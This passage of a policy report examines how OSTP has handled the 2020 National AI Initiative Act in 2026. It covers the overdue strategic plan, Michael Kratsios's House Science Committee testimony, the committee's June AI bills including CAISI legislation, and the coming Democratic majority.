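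A separate council of agencies' chief AI officers deals with how the government itself uses AI, so it is not a substitute for a body that coordinates research. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that under Trump the council concentrates on speeding up adoption.

### The missing strategic plan

The administration began replacing the 2023 strategic plan early. On 29 April 2025 NITRD's coordination office asked the public, on OSTP's behalf, how to rewrite "the previous administration's" plan to keep the United States ahead in AI. The new edition was to cover the next three to five years and focus on research that only the federal government was likely to support. Comments closed on 29 May, and by 11 June NITRD had posted 332 responses. It also planned to draw on the much larger set of comments on the AI Action Plan.

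The Action Plan then recommended "publishing a new National AI Research and Development (R&D) Strategic Plan" and assigned OSTP to lead the work (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). In January 2026, the House Science Committee still described the new plan as a recommendation, with the request for comments as the only step taken.

The 2023 edition is dated 23 May 2023, and the 2020 Act requires an update at least every three years, so the next was due by 23 May 2026. It does not seem to have appeared. The 2023 edition was still the latest in NITRD's list of AI publications in late June. The White House page of OSTP news lists no new plan among releases from 22 May to 29 October, and OSTP's list of major documents did not include one in late November. OSTP could have published a plan without listing it in any of these places, but that would be unusual for a national strategy. On this evidence,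 the plan is more than six months late, which is already a longer delay than the 2023 edition had.

A staff shortage may be part of the explanation, but OSTP produced other large documents in the same period. Kratsios released *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report on the future of American research, in July 2026, and a national security science strategy followed in August.

The AI chapter of NITRD's May 2026 report is the closest thing to a preview of the new priorities. It groups federal AI research into six areas: next-generation AI, human-AI collaboration, security and resilience, datasets and test environments, standards and evaluation, and partnerships. Most come directly from the nine strategies of 2023. International collaboration, which had its own strategy in 2023, is now part of partnerships and "must advance U.S. security, economic competitiveness, and global influence". Workforce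 training has moved to a separate chapter.

The ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, a separate strategy in every edition since 2016, no longer have their own area. Safety research, including work on making AI systems easier to interpret and control, remains under security. If the new strategic plan follows the same outline, it may not comply with the 2020 Act, which requires it to cover ethical, legal and societal issues.

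### Does the AI Action Plan satisfy the 2020 Act?

The administration can argue that it is doing what Congress wanted through different documents. The 2020 Act was meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and make agencies work together, and the Action Plan gives agencies far more specific tasks than the strategic plans did. At *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kratsios traced the plan back to Trump's first-term policy, specifically his 2019 executive order on AI. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the committee's research subcommittee, also treated OSTP as the plan's natural overseer in *Opening statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*.

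The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that, as of 27 August 2026, seven of the plan's 103 recommendations were complete, 54 were partly implemented and nine were in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public information. In July the White House also announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific research. Measured by output alone, this is more than the Initiative Office produced.

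The case against is that Congress asked for particular things, and a president cannot replace them with others he prefers. The Action Plan supports this view because it recommends a new strategic plan, which would be unnecessary if it already were one. OSTP has also claimed compliance explicitly in other cases. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), the August document, opens by stating that it "satisfies the Congressional requirement" in a different law, the CHIPS and Science Act. NITRD made the same kind of claim for its spending report.

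This second reading is stronger on the strategic plan. The 2020 Act requires goals, priorities and metrics for research over several years, while a president can drop an action plan at any time. The Wilson Center found the administration's record strongest where a department could meet a recommendation by issuing a document, which makes the missing strategic plan harder to excuse. The center also suggested that Congress require regular public reports on the Action Plan, which the spending report does not provide.

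The administration has a better defence on the annual report, which was late and thin but did reach Congress. OSTP could probably meet the basic requirement for the Initiative Office by naming a director and assigning a few existing staff, which would not require a new appropriation or law.

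## The questioning of Michael Kratsios and the committee's bills in 2026

Michael Kratsios testified to the House Science Committee's Research and Technology Subcommittee on 14 January 2026. The hearing was about the AI Action Plan, but the committee's hearing charter also linked it to the 2020 Act. The committee was considering how to reauthorize (renew and update) that Act. It was a good time to ask how OSTP was carrying out the Act, because the annual report on AI spending was more than five months late and a new strategic plan was due by May.

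Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, said in his opening statement that the Act directs agencies to support AI research and that the Trump administration's vision closely matched the committee's bipartisan work. Nobody then asked Kratsios whether OSTP was carrying out its duties under the Act. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026) records questions from 22 members, none about the Initiative Office, NITRD or the strategic plan. The subcommittee accepted written questions for another ten days, so members may have raised these subjects in writing.

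David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, came closest to raising the Initiative Office when he asked how agencies coordinate on AI in farming and transport. Kratsios said OSTP brings agencies together through the NSTC. A farmer's drone, for instance, concerns the agencies for aviation, agriculture and homeland security. The 2020 Act created the Initiative Office to support much of this coordination, but Rouzer did not ask who was running it.

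Kratsios also told Babin that AI was the one area where the administration had kept its proposed funding consistent while trying to shrink the budget. The much lower 2026 request for AI research in the overdue spending report would have given members a reason to challenge him, but they did not have the report's figures in January.

### State laws, CAISI and self-improving AI

Jay Obernolte, who chaired the hearing, began with preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In December 2025 Trump had signed an order directing the Department of Justice to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from them. Obernolte wanted Congress first to define what the federal government should regulate and then leave the rest to the states, and he asked Kratsios where to divide the two. Kratsios argued that 50 sets of rules favour large technology companies,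 which can afford to comply, over start-ups. He said the order directed him and David Sacks to work on legislation, and that this legislation should not override lawful state measures on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. He did not name any state law that the legislation should override.

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected to OSTP's role in judging which state laws are too burdensome. He asked what in the Constitution gave the office's director the power to overrule state legislatures. Kratsios replied that the job belonged to the secretary of commerce, who would consult him. When Beyer asked if he would have a say in the criteria, Kratsios called it "a process to be determined". The order was only a month old, but this was still a vague answer from one of the two officials working on the legislation.

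In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In July, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting for the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

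At the January hearing, Obernolte also asked whether Congress should write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law. CAISI, which is part of NIST, tests advanced AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured it in June 2025. Obernolte thought it unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency for work that needs continuity. Kratsios said CAISI was very important and should focus on standards, but he did not say whether Congress should write it into law.

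Kratsios told Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, that there was an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a small number of frontier models, the most capable ones. He expected industry to rely mostly on models adapted for particular jobs in finance, health or agriculture, and he thought NIST could contribute most by working out how to measure those. Obernolte's later bill would instead have CAISI concentrate on AI systems that could affect national or economic security.

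George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He thought not having a plan was irresponsible. Kratsios said the government should fund researchers working on the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. Whitesides used his last minute to criticise cuts to science. He could have asked whether the new edition of the strategic plan, which sets the government's priorities for AI research, would include research on self-improvement.

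### The questions Kratsios passed on

Eleven Democrats and 11 Republicans questioned Kratsios. He referred eight of them to another agency or its guidance for at least part of an answer, and seven of those eight were Democrats.

| Member | Subject | Where Kratsios pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Haley Stevens (D) | Support for small manufacturers | Commerce |
| Zoe Lofgren (D) | Federal use of the Grok chatbot | White House budget office |
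| Suhas Subramanyam (D) | Job losses at NIST | Commerce |
| Suzanne Bonamici (D) | A research hub on AI and work | Labor |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | A cancelled chip institute; "truthful" AI outputs | Commerce; White House budget office |
| Scott Franklin (R) | Changes to export controls | Commerce |
| Laura Friedman (D) | Federal use of Grok | White House budget office |
| Don Beyer (D) | Burdensome state laws | Commerce |

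Some of these referrals were reasonable, because OSTP does not run NIST or buy software for other agencies. It was only partly reasonable to refer Lofgren's questions about Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had recently made Grok produce sexual images of people, including children, without their consent. Federal agencies could use Grok through a deal xAI signed in September 2025 with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. Lofgren asked whether Kratsios had helped arrange the deal, whether it was still active, whether he had tried to suspend agencies' use of Grok, and whether he had briefed the president or contacted the Justice Department.

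Kratsios said he was not involved in purchasing and cited an April 2025 budget office memo on responsible use of AI. He said agencies should remove employees who misused the tools. He did not say whether he had briefed Trump, a question only he could answer. Lofgren had asked all her questions at once, which let him choose which ones to answer. Lofgren announced a letter to start an investigation and invited Republicans to sign it. As a member of the minority, she could not compel a reply, and she does not appear to have published any findings.

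Subramanyam, a former OSTP employee, said NIST had fired more than 400 people and asked how that fitted with a campaign to recruit technologists into government. Kratsios called these separate issues and said more than 35,000 people had shown interest in the campaign. He said he did not know about the particular firings at NIST, but defended reorganising agencies around their legal duties and the president's aims.

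Foushee asked about SMART USA, a semiconductor institute in her North Carolina district. The institute was meant to use AI and digital simulations to improve chip manufacturing, which the Action Plan also recommends. The administration had cancelled the institute's $285 million award a month earlier, saying SMART USA did not meet administration priorities. Kratsios did not know any details and promised to ask Lutnick's team.

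Foushee then asked about the December order, which told the commerce secretary to consult Kratsios in identifying state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". She asked what that phrase meant and whether it would cover a system that detects breast cancer. Kratsios referred her three times to a budget office memo, which was a poor answer to a question about state laws because, by his own description, the memo is guidance on what agencies buy.

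Kratsios could also have given Stevens a fuller answer. She asked him to commit to making NIST's manufacturing programmes central to a national strategy that OSTP and NIST were updating. He said he would talk to Lutnick, although Congress had assigned the strategy to the NSTC, which OSTP runs.

### What the June bills would change

On 25 June 2026 the committee approved ten AI bills. The most important for the 2020 Act is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the committee approved 29–0. Obernolte introduced it with four co-sponsors, including Babin and Foushee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The bill would add CAISI to the 2020 Act under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

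The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let companies volunteer their AI systems for tests of security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI would also compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries and help NIST write voluntary standards. It could not issue regulations, and no government could use what a company shared with CAISI to regulate that company. These provisions would expire after five years.

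OSTP would get modest new work. Within 180 days, its director would help define which AI systems CAISI covers, and CAISI would have to consult OSTP about its duties. The White House would have to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on AI policy, and that director could send recommendations directly to OSTP and the National Security Council.

The bill would also require a yearly report on CAISI's budget, goals, priorities and metrics within 90 days of the president's budget request. The AI spending report has the same deadline, but the CAISI report would go to two committees instead of 15, so the Science Committee would be much more clearly responsible for making sure it is delivered.

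The bill substantially amends the 2020 Act but falls well short of the renewal envisioned in the January charter. It does not change the Initiative Office, the interagency committee or the strategic plan, and it does not extend the Initiative beyond its end date of 1 January 2031. The House Science Committee's list of amendments from 25 June does not address these subjects either.

Two Democrats got further with amendments than by questioning Kratsios. In January Bill Foster of Illinois had urged him to have NIST help set standards for communication between AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Kratsios said his team had just been discussing the idea. In June the committee adopted Foster's amendment on standards for such agents. It also adopted one from Whitesides directing CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, a subject close to his question about self-improving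 systems.

CAISI's funding was harder to settle. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. He then withdrew it, saying it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. Babin also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the amount to endanger the bill later. Whatever amount the bill authorized, appropriators would still have to provide the money. Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted the limit of 15 experts hired under special pay rules.

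In early August, Modern Action, a website that follows legislation, still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as will those of the CREATE AI Act, the bill on the National AI Research Resource, which the committee also approved 29–0. Another bill, H.R. 9506, would amend the 2020 Act to require OSTP's director to run a prize competition. It went to the committee on 29 June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9506 (119th)*, but was not among the ten bills.

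### The July hearing on research money

Kratsios returned on 22 July to discuss research priorities for fiscal 2027. That morning the White House had announced nearly $5 billion in commitments related to the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *OSTP’s Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* (2026). At the January hearing he had described Genesis as the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo programme, intended to double the output of American research in a decade. He had also said that OSTP was responsible for leading it and bringing in other agencies, companies and foreign partners.

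Lofgren asked whether any of the $5 billion came from money Congress had given the National Science Foundation (NSF). She also asked about reports that the administration was taking nearly $1 billion from NSF for a $1.5 billion project backed by OSTP. Kratsios said he was not familiar with the details and referred her to NSF. He argued that the country should direct more of its research towards "grand challenges" that only the government can organise. Lofgren said the committee supported some of those efforts, including work on quantum technology and fusion, but that she was worried about the wider scientific enterprise.

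Whitesides cited figures from Grant Witness, a project that tracks federal research grants. The number of NSF grants had fallen by 55 per cent between fiscal 2024 and 2026, and their total value by 30 per cent. Whitesides said that fewer, larger grants would hurt the young scientists whom Kratsios wanted to help. Kratsios promised to look into it and said he would be happy to see the numbers move back towards earlier levels.

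The sharpest exchange was over who approves grants. Lofgren displayed a chart that she said came from a source at NSF. One of its labels referred to coordination with the White House and DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Kratsios denied that the White House chooses which proposals get funding. Whitesides reminded him that false testimony to Congress is a felony, and Kratsios repeated that nobody at OSTP was involved in individual grant decisions. When asked about groups of grants, he said he did not know what that meant. He clearly denied involvement in individual grant decisions, but OSTP could still influence which kinds of research NSF invites proposals for.

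Republicans were more concerned with how NSF chose research. Babin argued that its reviewers are biased because university staff lean liberal, and that the Biden administration had used grants to promote diversity and environmental justice. In May the White House had proposed that political appointees approve research awards. Babin asked how the planned changes to grant policy would restore accountability to voters and elected officials. Lofgren had called the proposal a "fatal blow" to American leadership in science, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump Administration for Plan to Politicize Research Funding* (2026).

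Two days after the hearing, *Nature* reported that $300 million from NSF's budget for mathematics and physical sciences would go to an OSTP-led programme called Grand Research Challenges. Lofgren and Whitesides wrote to Kratsios on 9 August that he had apparently misled the committee, and asked for a briefing by 14 August. Their letter, in the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Whitesides Demand Transparency on OSTP Initiative Funded with NSF Money* (2026), relies partly on unnamed sources, so it does not prove that Kratsios knew the details when he testified. But his answer on 22 July looks weak given the *Nature* report, because his own office leads the programme. Directing hundreds of millions of dollars would also give OSTP far more power over research than its own small budget does.

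The strategic plan was two months overdue by this hearing. Neither FedScoop's account nor the August letter includes a question about the plan.

### The change of majority

Democrats won control of the House on 3 November, and Lofgren is likely to chair the committee from January 2027. She told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, 2026) that she planned to investigate cancelled Department of Energy grants, money apparently withheld from NSF, the closure of the Environmental Protection Agency's research office, and political appointees' control over grants. As chair she could call Kratsios to hearings herself, and the committee could issue subpoenas, though the White House might claim privilege for him as a presidential adviser.

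Her legislative priorities are quantum technology, fusion and AI. She expects AI to be the hardest because it has become more politicised. Democrats have also been working on AI policy outside the committee. According to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025), they set up a commission on AI and the economy in December 2025 to study safeguards and the technology's economic, safety and health effects, with Foushee as a co-chair and Lofgren as an ex officio co-chair.

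Babin's office did not answer FedScoop's questions about Republican plans in the minority, but the party's work in 2026 showed its aims. In January Babin said he wanted laws to widen access to federal computing, support research, train workers, and provide independent testing and agreed standards for AI. Obernolte wants to write CAISI into law, increase its funding, and create one set of national rules for the most advanced models. Mike Kennedy of Utah has proposed putting the Genesis Mission into law. The June votes showed that Democrats share several of these goals, so a Democratic majority could continue some of this work.

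The larger disagreement is over how much discretion the administration should have. Lofgren wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", and Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, wants to give agencies much less discretion. They were talking about research funding, but the 2020 Act leaves OSTP similar discretion over the Initiative Office and its staffing. Stricter wording would need to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it.
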